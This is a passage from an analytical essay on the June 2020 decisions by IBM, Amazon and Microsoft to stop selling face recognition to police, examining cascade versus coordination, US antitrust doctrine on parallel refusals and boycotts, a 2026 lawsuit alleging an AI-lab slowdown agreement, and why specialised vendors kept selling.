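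If the protests alone had made each company certain to act by the end of June, and each had picked its day independently and at random from the 26 working days after the killing, a rough calculation puts the chance of all three acting within four consecutive working days at only about 5%. The true chance is higher, because the days were not all alike. The reform bill arrived on the Monday and the funeral was on the Tuesday, and either could have prompted several companies at once.

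The bill is the strongest alternative to the cascade as an explanation. Amazon came closest to explaining its timing when it remarked that "in recent days" Congress had appeared ready to regulate face recognition. It did not mention IBM. Amazon may have been watching Congress, and might have paused that week even if IBM had not acted.

The case for a cascade is much stronger for Microsoft. Smith brought up IBM and Amazon himself, and called what they had done "obviously similar to what we are doing". He spoke a day after campaigners singled out Microsoft as the company that still had to act. Microsoft had no police sales to stop, so it had little reason to announce anything unless people were asking why it had not joined the others.

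The best explanation therefore combines a shared cause with a cascade. The protests and the bill moved IBM, which was already leaving the business. IBM's letter then probably helped to move Amazon, and the two companies' announcements together almost certainly moved Microsoft. Emails or phone records showing that one company told another its plans in advance would overturn this explanation, as would drafts with shared wording. If Amazon's records showed that it had approved the pause before Monday 8 June, IBM's letter could not have been the reason. A shared cause would then be the better explanation for Amazon's pause, though this would not be evidence of a deal.

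### Smith's race to the bottom

Smith had been arguing since 2018 that companies could not solve this problem by refusing one at a time. His argument appears in Microsoft's July 2018 post, in the Brookings speech that December, and in a post published with the speech, Microsoft's *Facial recognition*. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some customers will use face recognition to violate people's rights, and a responsible company turns them down. (Smith said that Microsoft had done so.)
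2. A customer that one company turns down can buy from another.
3. The company that refuses therefore loses business without preventing the harm.
4. If this continues, less careful sellers can "cause the market to tip" in their favour.
5. Companies then have to choose between social responsibility and market success, and more of them sell. This is the "race to the bottom".
6. Only a law that binds every seller, a "floor of responsibility", can stop the race.

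In the Daily Herald article *Problems with facial recognition easy to see, hard to manage*, Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor whose work Microsoft partly funded, also raised the concern that customers would go elsewhere. He thought campaigners were aiming at the wrong target, since the public ought to be able to control its own government agencies without asking technology companies to do it.

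The fourth step is the weakest. A market can tip toward the leading seller when its lead helps it gain a larger one, for example because each new customer brings data that improves the product. Smith did not explain why this should happen with face recognition.

Microsoft also stood to gain from the law it wanted. Smith proposed that sellers should have to open their services to independent testing. Microsoft's algorithms had come at or near the top of NIST's tests, while Amazon had still not submitted any by June 2020, a NIST spokesperson told VentureBeat. Smith tried to reassure his Brookings audience that Microsoft wanted a law "not because we're behind, but because we are ahead". But a company that is ahead has its own reasons to want compulsory tests, even if its argument for them is right. It is harder to picture Microsoft and Amazon as partners when Microsoft was lobbying for a rule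 that would have been awkward for Amazon.

Smith's warning in June 2020 concerned a different problem from the one he raised in 2018. In 2018 he worried that some companies would refuse and others would not, and enough companies refusing together would have done much to solve that problem. In 2020 he worried about what happens when all the responsible companies do refuse. More cooperation among the big companies would not stop the remaining firms from selling to police. The newer warning also assumes that police would do less harm with Microsoft's software than with someone else's, which critics who object to the surveillance itself have no reason to accept.

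### Whether the incentives applied

The 2018 argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by selling whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither sold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that police sales earn 6 for a company that has the market to itself, or 3 each for two companies that share it. Suppose also that each company that sells makes the public distrust face recognition in general, which costs each of the two companies 2. The left half of the table shows one company's result with these numbers. The right half keeps the damage the same but cuts police revenue to a sixth, so that a lone seller earns 1 and two sellers earn 0.5 each.

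| The company's choice | Large police market, rival refuses | Large police market, rival sells | Small police market, rival refuses | Small police market, rival sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sell | 4 | −1 | −1 | −3.5 |

In the large market, each company does better by selling whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 0 if the rival refuses, and −1 rather than −2 if the rival sells. Both therefore sell and get −1, though each would get 0 if neither sold. They need a law or a binding agreement to make both refuse. In the small market, each company does better by refusing whatever its rival does, so neither needs a promise from the other. Refusing becomes the better choice when a company's police revenue drops below 2, which is the damage it does to itself by selling.

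The three companies look much more like the small market. Microsoft had no sales to US police departments, and VentureBeat reported that IBM had no publicly known face recognition contracts in the United States. According to Wen and Holweg, Rekognition brought in about $3 million from all its customers, including police, in 2018, or roughly 0.01% of Amazon's $25.7 billion in cloud revenue. They suggest that this made Rekognition financially important to Amazon. That is unconvincing for such a small share, though they also point out that Amazon expected sales to governments to grow quickly.

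Expected growth is the best reason to think the dilemma applied after all. The 2018 Bloomberg report in the Daily Herald put the market for video surveillance equipment at $18.5 billion a year. Most of that had nothing to do with identifying suspects, but it gives an idea of the market companies hoped to get a share of. A company with small sales that hoped for much larger ones would want a pledge it could later get out of, and Amazon and Microsoft both made one. IBM, which had been giving up on the business since 2019, set no end date.

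A company that refused could also lose business outside the police market. FedScoop reported that the day after Smith's announcement, Richard Grenell, until recently the acting director of national intelligence, tweeted that Microsoft should be barred from federal contracts. Microsoft had so much government business that a threat like that from someone still in office could have mattered far more than lost police sales.

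On the other hand, refusing can be good for business. When Google held back its face recognition service in December 2018, it pointed out that it had done so "unlike some other companies". In June 2020 a Google spokesperson again told reporters that Google had been the first major company to make that decision. Google had refused without waiting for its competitors, then used the refusal to make itself look better than them. By contrast, in the large-market half of the table, a company that refuses alone gets the worst result. Smith's argument probably describes companies that depend on police contracts better than it describes Google or Microsoft.

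### The pledge that the big companies did not sign

The companies could have signed an existing common commitment, the Safe Face Pledge, at any time during the week of the refusals. The Algorithmic Justice League and Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology launched the pledge on 11 December 2018, five days after Smith's speech. It covered "facial analysis technology", meaning any automated system that evaluates human faces or heads, so it applied to face identification as well as face analysis.

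The Algorithmic Justice League's *Safe Face Pledge* sets out far more detailed terms than anything the three companies announced in 2020. Signatories agreed not to sell to law enforcement for criminal cases unless a legislature had publicly considered the harms and authorised the use. They also agreed not to supply systems for finding targets where someone might use lethal force. They had to find out who their customers were, let outsiders test their products for bias, and write the pledge into their contracts, so that a customer who broke the terms would have to stop using the software. Within six months they had to publish a statement of how they were complying.

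Microsoft's later promise was stricter than the Safe Face Pledge in one respect. Under the pledge, a city council could allow police sales by passing an ordinance, while Microsoft said it would wait for a national law. But the pledge covered federal police and immigration agencies, which Microsoft's promise left out, and it gave outsiders some means of checking compliance.

The organisers urged eight companies by name to sign, including IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Japanese biometrics supplier NEC. At the launch, Algorithmic Justice League (2018) announced that three much smaller companies had signed. Yoti was a British digital identity company, Simprints built biometric tools for development work in Africa and South Asia, and Robbie.AI analysed faces in everyday settings. The organisers' descriptions of these businesses don't suggest that any of them depended on selling to police,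 so they probably gave up very little by signing.

Microsoft and Facebook told Bloomberg that they were reviewing the pledge, and Google declined to comment. Laura Moy, who ran the Georgetown centre, expected some large vendors to stay out "because they want these government contracts". She may well be right, but the contracts cannot be the whole explanation, because in June 2020 all three companies gave up some police business and still did not sign. Buolamwini's group renewed its call for signatures on 9 June, and four days later The Nation Thailand reported that none of the big companies had responded. Perhaps they disliked the outside testing and compliance reports more than the limits on police sales. If the three companies had wanted to act together, they could have signed the existing pledge, but each chose to write its own text. The organisers closed the pledge in February 2021.

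## How US antitrust law separates parallel refusals from a boycott

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft almost certainly acted within the law in June 2020 if each decided independently to stop selling face recognition to police. If they had agreed with one another to stop, the same announcements could have led to a lawsuit for triple damages.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Each of these requires at least two parties, so a company acting alone cannot violate Section 1. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a private business may generally choose its customers. The case involved a soap maker that stopped selling to shops that undercut its suggested prices. Section 2 of the Act sometimes limits that freedom for monopolists, but none of the three companies was close to having a monopoly in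 selling face recognition to police.

### When judges infer an agreement

Companies that make an illegal agreement rarely write it down, so judges and juries often have to infer it from what the companies did. The Supreme Court has set the limits of that inference mainly in three cases.

In 1934 the manager of two chains that dominated the cinema business in Texas cities wrote to eight film distributors. He wanted them to require the cheaper cinemas that showed films later in their run to charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and to stop showing the best films in double bills. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew that the other seven had received the same demand, and they largely complied.

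In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court upheld a finding that the eight distributors had agreed to impose the conditions, although there was no direct evidence that they had discussed them with each other. A distributor that imposed the conditions alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business to its rivals, while all eight stood to gain if they acted together. The conditions were also a sharp break with past practice, and the distributors did not call as witnesses the executives who had made the decision. The Court added that a formal agreement was unnecessary, since it was enough that the distributors had joined the plan "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

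*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) had the opposite outcome. The Crest was a new cinema in a shopping centre about six miles from downtown Baltimore. Its owner asked the film distributors one by one for first showings, and each refused, reserving them for the eight downtown cinemas. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The Crest drew on an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's, so each distributor had a good reason to refuse, whatever the others did. The Court held that parallel behaviour, even "conscious parallelism", is evidence a jury may consider but does not prove an agreement by itself.

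*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to start. Telephone and internet subscribers sued the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T, alleging that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct newcomers. The plaintiffs quoted the head of one company, Qwest, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might "turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court threw the case out before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. It held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that conduct that could equally result from separate decisions is not enough.

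In a footnote, the Court listed innocent explanations for parallel conduct that a complaint has to overcome. One of them, "independent responses to common stimuli", could describe the three companies' refusals in the weeks after George Floyd's death.

### The plus factors in June 2020

Since parallel conduct is not enough, plaintiffs look for "plus factors", which are further facts that would be hard to explain unless the companies had agreed. There is no official list, but *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) is a useful guide. In that case, the federal appeals court for the western states, including Amazon's and Microsoft's home state of Washington, rejected a claim that guitar makers had conspired over advertised prices.

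**Acting against self-interest.** This factor often matters most. If a company does something costly that would pay off only if its rivals did the same, it has probably had some assurance from them. The Texas distributors were in that position. In June 2020, refusing alone cost little because the three companies had almost no police sales to lose. A plaintiff's best reply would be that Amazon hoped for a much larger police market. But Amazon committed to a pause of only one year, so its announcement put few of those future sales at risk.

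**A sudden change of policy.** Amazon changed suddenly, after defending its police sales for two years, but IBM had been retreating since 2019 and Microsoft had already turned down at least one police customer. The largest protests in years are a plausible reason even for Amazon's change.

The guitar makers adopted similar policies over several years, which the judges thought too slow to suggest collusion. Three refusals in four days look more suspicious. *Twombly* gives a clearer example of suspicious timing, in which competitors all make the same complicated and unprecedented price change at once, with no discernible reason other than an agreement. The June pledges, by contrast, had an obvious trigger and differed in length, conditions and the customers they covered.

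All three companies wanted to avoid bad publicity, but this shared motive is weak evidence of an agreement because every company has it. The judges in the guitar case gave little weight to a shared wish for profit for the same reason.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all belonged to the Partnership on AI, but shared membership is weak evidence of an agreement. The guitar makers had also met at trade association events, and the judges held that merely attending such meetings does not suggest an illegal agreement. An email in which one company told another its plans would be much stronger evidence.

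The nearest equivalent of the Texas letter, as an invitation to act together, was the Safe Face Pledge, which none of the three companies signed. If all three had signed, a plaintiff would at least have had a common text with their names on it. Their lawyers would have had to consider whether signing amounted to an agreement with each other or to three separate promises to a campaign group.

Collusion is easier to sustain when a few sellers control the market and can see whether any of them cheats. Police could buy face recognition from companies other than IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, and none of the three would publish a list of its police customers, so cheating would have been hard to detect.

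Only the timing of the refusals and Amazon's change of policy suggest an agreement, and the protests can explain both. On the public record, an antitrust complaint about the June 2020 refusals would very probably have failed under *Twombly*, and nobody seems to have filed one.

### If the three had agreed

If an email had turned up in which the three companies promised each other to stop selling face recognition to police, a plaintiff could prove an agreement but would still have to show that it unreasonably restrained trade. Since 1911, courts have read Section 1 to prohibit only unreasonable restraints, because almost every contract restrains somebody.

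Judges condemn some kinds of agreement *per se*, without asking what effect they had or why the parties made them. Price-fixing is the standard example. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, by examining their actual effect on competition. The choice of rule often decides the case, because under the per se rule the plaintiff wins by proving the agreement and the resulting injury.

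A group boycott, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with someone, used to be a clear per se offence. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco accused the department store next door of getting big manufacturers to stop supplying the shop. The defendants pointed out that shoppers could buy the same appliances from hundreds of other shops nearby, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence.

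The Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) and *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Courts now treat a boycott as illegal per se mostly when powerful firms cut off customers or suppliers to stop them from dealing with a competitor. An agreement among IBM, Amazon and Microsoft not to sell face recognition to police would not fit that description, because police could still have bought from other companies, which would have gained business.

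A police force that wanted to sue would do better to call the deal a limit on output. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to sell less, because restricting supply raises prices much as price-fixing does. An agreement to sell nothing to one class of customer could fall under the same rule. The companies would answer that they were leaving a line of business altogether and had no plan to raise anybody's price. No Supreme Court case is very close to these facts, so a careful lawyer would not have promised the companies that a judge would apply the rule of reason, though a judge might well have done so.

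Under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court set it out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that less restrictive means could have achieved it. A police force would probably have failed at the first step, because the three companies had very few police customers and other companies were selling similar software.

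This defence weakens as the refusal becomes more effective. If the three companies had controlled the market, they could have kept the technology from police, but a plaintiff would then have had little trouble proving harm. Any joint refusal meant to keep a dangerous product out of circulation has the same problem, because it needs wide participation to work, and wide participation increases the legal risk.

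Damages in 2020 would have been small. A successful plaintiff recovers three times its loss, plus legal costs, but a county would have lost roughly the extra price of buying from another supplier. An injunction ordering the companies to drop any agreement would have mattered more. Violating Section 1 is also a crime, though prosecutors generally bring charges only for price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing markets.

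### Good motives

The companies would presumably have argued in court that they were protecting people from wrongful arrest and surveillance, but that defence is much weaker in antitrust law than it sounds.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that barred its members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings less safe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a defendant could not win by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The Court wrote that exceptions for "potentially dangerous goods and services" "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

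Smith's warning about a race to the bottom was much like the engineers' argument that competition pushes careful sellers to behave like careless ones. Smith avoided the legal problem by asking Congress for a law that would bind everyone. If Microsoft had used the same argument to defend a private agreement with Amazon, *Professional Engineers* would have been a precedent against it.

The case still allows companies to defend a joint rule by showing that it improves competition, for example because a common safety standard gives buyers confidence in a product they would otherwise avoid. That argument is hard to apply to a refusal to sell the product at all.

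*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) comes closer to the imagined deal, because the customer was a government and the cause was popular. About 100 lawyers in Washington, DC regularly defended people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city paid more, arguing that higher pay would improve poor defendants' representation. The city gave in within about two weeks and raised the rate to $35 an hour.

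The Supreme Court held that this was a per se violation, "no matter how altruistic the motives" of the lawyers may have been. A lower court had wanted proof that the lawyers had market power, but the justices did not require it. They compared per se rules to speed limits, which apply even to a driver who hurts nobody. Still, the lawyers had acted together to raise their own pay, and the technology companies would have had no such aim.

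### Political boycotts and petitions

The trial lawyers had also invoked the First Amendment, which protects speech, association and petitions to the government. They relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a case about a boycott of white-owned shops that Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began in 1966. The residents' demands included desegregated schools, the hiring of Black police officers and an end to verbal abuse by police. The merchants sued for lost earnings, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

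The Mississippi boycotters in *Claiborne* were customers seeking equal rights. In the trial lawyers' case, the Court refused to extend *Claiborne* to competitors who stood to profit from their own boycott. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could have argued that their cause was similar to the Mississippi boycotters', but they would have been boycotting as competing sellers. Microsoft would also have been vulnerable to the objection that it stood to gain from the law it wanted.

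IBM was leaving the business and stood to gain less, so it could have claimed more credibly to be acting on conscience. The Supreme Court has not directly decided whether competing sellers may jointly refuse a customer for moral reasons when they gain nothing by it, but a case outside antitrust suggests caution. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo, with no obvious economic gain. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), the Court held that they had broken labour law and that the First Amendment did not protect them.

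Petitioning the government is much safer. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt their competitors, the trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to get a law passed, even if their motives are selfish. The three technology companies could therefore have met to draft a joint letter asking Congress to ban police face recognition, and all signed it.

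That protection covers asking Congress for a law and any harm that follows if Congress passes it. It does not cover a commercial boycott meant to pressure legislators, which is why the trial lawyers lost this argument too. Microsoft's promise not to sell to police until Congress passed a suitable law was lawful as one company's policy. If all three companies had agreed on that condition, the agreement would have looked much like the lawyers' refusal to work until the city raised their pay.

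### The September 2026 lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic*, now before a federal court in northern California, may test the line between public statements and an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They make a single claim under Section 1, according to Levine (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, which they call a limit on output and quality.

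The alleged agreement began to form in July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs say a working group of company representatives has also met regularly since then.

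On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for "industry-wide coordination". Within about an hour Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay that day. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on press reports and public statements by named executives, and contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

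These allegations are much stronger evidence of an agreement than anything known about June 2020. Campaigners, rather than a competitor, had urged Amazon and Microsoft to follow IBM. Amodei asked rivals directly to coordinate, and the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. This closely resembles the pattern in *Interstate Circuit*. The July statement also supplies the plus factor missing in 2020, because its signatories acknowledged that competition made it hard for a company to slow down alone.

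The companies have good answers to at least parts of this. Agreeing with an essay is different from promising to do what it proposes, and the remark by Qwest's head did not save the complaint in *Twombly*. The Texas letter also set exact terms, including a ticket price, while a call to "pace" progress does not specify how much anyone must slow down. The claim against SpaceXAI looks especially weak, since Lehane did not name it among the companies working together and Musk's post is most naturally read as an opinion. OpenAI is more exposed because, according to an allegation Levine reports, Altman committed the company to the first step of Amodei's plan.

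*Noerr* should protect the executives' appeals for government action. The plaintiffs seem to have anticipated this, because they accept that the companies may lobby for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and that each may slow down on its own. But they use the discussion of an exemption as evidence. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a "narrow waiver" from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. A judge could also read the exchange more favorably, as Amodei asking for permission and Altman describing work that didn't need it.

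The new case by AI subscribers is weaker on harm than a hypothetical case over the 2020 refusals would be. Washington County, Oregon, lost a working search tool within days of Amazon's announcement. The subscribers cannot yet point to a worse product, and they concede in their complaint that any slowdown has not had time to show. They argue that they will pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. An agreement can violate Section 1 before anyone acts on it, but private plaintiffs need an actual injury to collect damages, or a threatened one to get an injunction. To measure the injury, the subscribers would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

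The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and *Professional Engineers* does not require them to. The companies will probably argue that safety cooperation should be judged under the rule of reason. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked a similar question in November, whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Even under the rule of reason, the AI companies could not easily argue that their share of the market was too small to matter, which is the best defence available to IBM, Amazon and Microsoft.

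The plaintiffs had served all four companies by early October, and the companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court has scheduled its first case conference for 23 December 2026.

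## Why specialised vendors kept selling

Police forces could still buy face recognition from other companies after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft refused to sell it to them in June 2020. The research firm Gartner had counted more than 80 vendors worldwide in 2019, and those with American police contracts were mostly little known outside policing. Several of them told reporters that they would keep selling, and most of the others said nothing.

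### Who supplied the police

Clare Garvie, a Georgetown researcher, told Quartz that the market was hard to map because the companies changed names and owners so often. The available figures come from journalists and from the vendors, who had an incentive to appear popular. The Wall Street Journal gathered several of these figures in June 2020, and both *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* and Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements* summarise its report. CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* adds what some vendors said about their sales that summer.

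| Vendor | Base | Police customers | Who counted, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEC | Japan | 20 agencies | Wall Street Journal, June 2020 |
| Idemia | France | No total; clients included the New York police | Wall Street Journal, June 2020 |
| Cognitec | Germany | No count; larger in the US than Ayonix | CNN, mid-2020 |
| Rank One | Colorado | No count; sold through integrators such as DataWorks Plus | Quartz, June 2020 |
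| DataWorks Plus | South Carolina | Over 30 large face recognition projects | The company, January 2017 |
| Ayonix | Japan | 60 to 70 contracts worldwide, some in the US | Its chief executive, mid-2020 |
| iOmniscient | Australia | A "handful" of US agencies | Wall Street Journal, June 2020 |
| Clearview AI | New York | 2,400 accounts in the US and Canada, some of them free trials | Wall Street Journal, June 2020 |

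These figures shouldn't be added up or used to rank the companies, because a free trial differs from a contract and a single "project" can cover a whole state. But Amazon had only one known police customer still using its software, and IBM and Microsoft had none. *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition* (2020), an Associated Press story in Courthouse News, also lists Motorola Solutions and Gemalto among the suppliers that many agencies relied on.

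Unlike the other specialised vendors, NEC is a large company. It had over 700 biometric installations in more than 70 countries, according to *NEC welcomes greater industry collaboration on facial recognition technology* (Niino, 2018). That total includes fingerprint and iris systems, and NEC also has a big computing and communications business.

### Resale

Many police forces bought face recognition from integrators, which license algorithms from other firms and sell complete systems built around them. These forces never dealt with the companies that wrote the algorithms.

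DataWorks Plus' *Facial Recognition & Real Time Video Feed Facial Recognition* (2017), a bid for a contract in Detroit, proposed licensing one algorithm from NEC and another from Rank One. DataWorks Plus would supply the rest itself, including the officers' search screen, links to the city's other police software, and 24-hour support. An officer would submit one photograph, both algorithms would search the gallery, and the screen would show each algorithm's candidates in a separate row.

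DataWorks Plus called its system "algorithm-agnostic". Detroit could switch to a better algorithm without retraining officers, because their screen would stay the same. The company offered this as protection against falling behind, but it would also protect a police force if a supplier refused on principle to serve it. If NEC had done so in June 2020, DataWorks Plus could have offered its customers another algorithm. A refusal by an integrator such as DataWorks Plus would be harder to overcome, since the customer would have to replace the whole system.

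Michigan shows how easily a state can change suppliers. Georgetown's *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) reported that the state police ran their searches on Cognitec and NEC algorithms, and DataWorks Plus described the system as its work. Atlas of Surveillance's *Michigan State Police* now lists Idemia as the vendor, under a contract of almost $15 million that runs to June 2027.

Resale also makes customer counts misleading. Law Officer reported that one Pennsylvania system, which DataWorks Plus built on NEC's algorithm, served more than 800 law enforcement and other state offices. The number of police forces using NEC's algorithm could therefore be far larger than its count of 20 agencies.

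When something goes wrong, each company in the chain can blame another. In late June 2020, news broke that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting after a search on the DataWorks Plus system. Officers had shown his picture in a photo line-up to a security guard who had seen only the surveillance footage. Rank One's chief executive, Brendan Klare, told Quartz that the police had gone against the industry's best practices. DataWorks Plus and NEC did not respond.

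### What the vendors said

Sadi Vural, the chief executive of Ayonix, was the bluntest. He told CNN that police departments were "good customers" and that there was no reason not to supply them. Rustom Kanga, who ran iOmniscient, thought some American officers had been "unduly brutal", but he believed this was a "management issue" and that taking away their technology would not solve it.

NEC's American president, Mark Ikeno, wrote of "sadness, anger, grief" over George Floyd's death and said that the company would keep its police partnerships. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, contrasted the withdrawals with his company's mission of protecting children and crime victims. Clearview also claimed to have solved racial bias, but AI Business noted that nobody had independently verified this. In a letter to a House committee, the company's lawyer argued that Clearview was a search engine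 and that regulating it would be like telling people which library books they could read (Ekeland, 2020).

Cognitec gave a more limited defence. Its marketing manager, Elke Oberg, said that police should use face recognition only to generate leads, and that the company had stopped offering a tool for identifying suspects in the field. (Cognitec's website still listed it.)

When Vice asked face recognition companies about their police work, few replied, and none of those that did said they sold to American police. The companies in CNN's article were therefore the ones willing to defend the business in public, so the article may make the industry look more confident than it was.

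### Why they stayed

The obvious explanation is money. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at Gartner, told CNN that face recognition was the specialised vendors' "bread and butter". In 2020, for example, Detroit's city council renewed its contract with DataWorks Plus for two years at $220,000, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers extend police face biometrics contract in Detroit*. That is $110,000 a year for maintenance, upgrades and licences, about 1,300 times what Washington County paid Amazon in monthly fees in a year.

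Money explains well why DataWorks Plus and Clearview kept selling, since both built their businesses around police customers. It explains NEC's decision less well, because NEC could have given up 20 police customers without endangering the company. But NEC did have ambitions in the United States. CNN described it as having focused on the American market, and a company that expects to grow there stands to lose future sales as well as current ones.

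A vendor's willingness to withhold face recognition from police seems to depend more on how much of its product relies on the technology than on how much of its income comes from police. Axon depended on police forces for its income but still ruled out face matching in 2019, because it could go on selling them body cameras. In July 2020 LexisNexis, a data company, similarly switched off the face-matching feature in Lumen, a police database that 84 Colorado agencies used, until legislation and policies on its use were in place. The agencies kept the rest of the product, so LexisNexis could withhold face matching without losing them as customers. If DataWorks Plus had stopped selling face recognition, the customers who used it would have had much less left to buy.

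Wolfcom, a smaller police technology company that also makes body cameras, is one exception to the pattern. It defended its plans for face recognition in March 2020, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*, though it could have followed Axon and sold cameras without the feature. Perhaps, as a small challenger, it needed to offer something the market leader did not.

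Many of these companies also had no consumer brand to protect. Campaigners could embarrass Amazon in front of millions of shoppers, but DataWorks Plus had no consumer products to boycott. The Williams case was a good test of whether this mattered, because the bad publicity concerned DataWorks Plus's own product and came at the height of the protests. The company did not respond to requests for comment, and the council renewed its contract by six votes to three. Clearview was already notorious, and Google, Facebook and Twitter had all sent it legal demands to stop collecting their users' pictures. But the reputation it had to lose was mainly with police officers, who were unlikely to stop using it just because civil liberties groups disliked it.

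Amazon and Microsoft had faced letters from their own employees, and Amazon had also faced shareholder votes. DataWorks Plus told Detroit that being privately owned let it make decisions "based on what is right for the customer". This was a sales pitch, but the description was also fair, because the company had no annual shareholder meeting for campaigners to attend. NEC again fits this explanation badly, since it had public shareholders and a large workforce. Press coverage from that summer contains no reports of either group pressing it to leave the American police market.

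Some executives clearly believed in what they sold, and NEC had the best grounds for doing so. Its algorithm was among the most accurate in NIST's tests, and one version showed no detectable demographic bias. If the objection to face recognition was that it made more mistakes on Black people, NEC could reasonably think this applied to its rivals and not to itself. But NIST tested software under controlled conditions, and Garvie pointed out that outsiders could not tell which version a police force was running. NEC's algorithm was also one of the two in the system that led police to Williams.

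It is hard to tell whether a vendor sells out of belief or self-interest when both favour selling. The best evidence of principle is a sale that a company gave up, so Cognitec's withdrawal of its field tool, if complete, is stronger evidence than any of the vendors' statements. Kanga said that iOmniscient chose its partners carefully, yet it had sold to the Hong Kong police. He explained that those deals came before local officers began to act like an arm of the Chinese police. That may excuse the sales, but they also show how little a seller can control once a customer has the system.

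Several executives told CNN that their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. Vural's theory was that the three companies were admitting the limits of their algorithms on different skin colours. This is unconvincing for Microsoft, whose algorithms had done well in NIST's tests, and harder to judge for IBM and Amazon, which had never submitted theirs. A rival's bad motives give a vendor grounds not to feel shamed into stopping, but they are not much of a reason to keep selling, and a company like Ayonix had little cause to feel shamed anyway.

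The vendors could also respond to the pressure by lobbying, which cost much less than leaving the market. Quartz found that the Security Industry Association, which represented Rank One, NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, was arguing for transparency and accountability rather than a ban. NEC had taken a similar position since 2018. Eight days after the Safe Face Pledge's organisers urged NEC by name to sign, the company's president published a statement welcoming "greater industry collaboration", but NEC is not known to have signed.

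### The gap that was hardly there

Writers often say that smaller vendors filled the gap the big companies left. The Next Web (2020), for instance, described a "gaping facial recognition hole" that Clearview could have filled.

Specialised vendors already had most of the police market before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft refused to sell to it. DataWorks Plus had installed systems for police in Chicago, Maryland and Los Angeles County by January 2017, when Amazon's Rekognition was only months old. Officers and others at police agencies had run almost 340,000 searches on Clearview by February 2020, according to BuzzFeed News, though some of those were tests and demonstrations. Washington County ran a little over a thousand searches a year on Rekognition. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown said in June 2020 that smaller, specialised firms held most of the contracts, according to National Law Review's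 *Take Video, But Secure a Warrant to Run Facial Recognition Software* (2020).

Parts of the federal government had little to replace either. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, said that its identity-checking pilots used nothing from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft. (It did not regard them as law enforcement in the first place.)

Specialised vendors may well have grown after June 2020, and Clearview says it did. But a vendor's growth is evidence of replacement only if its new customers would otherwise have bought from one of the three companies that withdrew. For example, a police force that signed up with Clearview in July without ever having considered Rekognition would have added to the use of face recognition rather than replaced a product that was no longer for sale.

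### How much the refusals removed

A simple formula separates what a company stops supplying from what its customers actually lose:

net reduction = withdrawn supply × (1 − replacement rate)

The replacement rate is the share of the withdrawn supply that other suppliers replace. It ranges from 0, where they replace nothing, to 1, where they replace everything and the refusal has no effect on the total supply.

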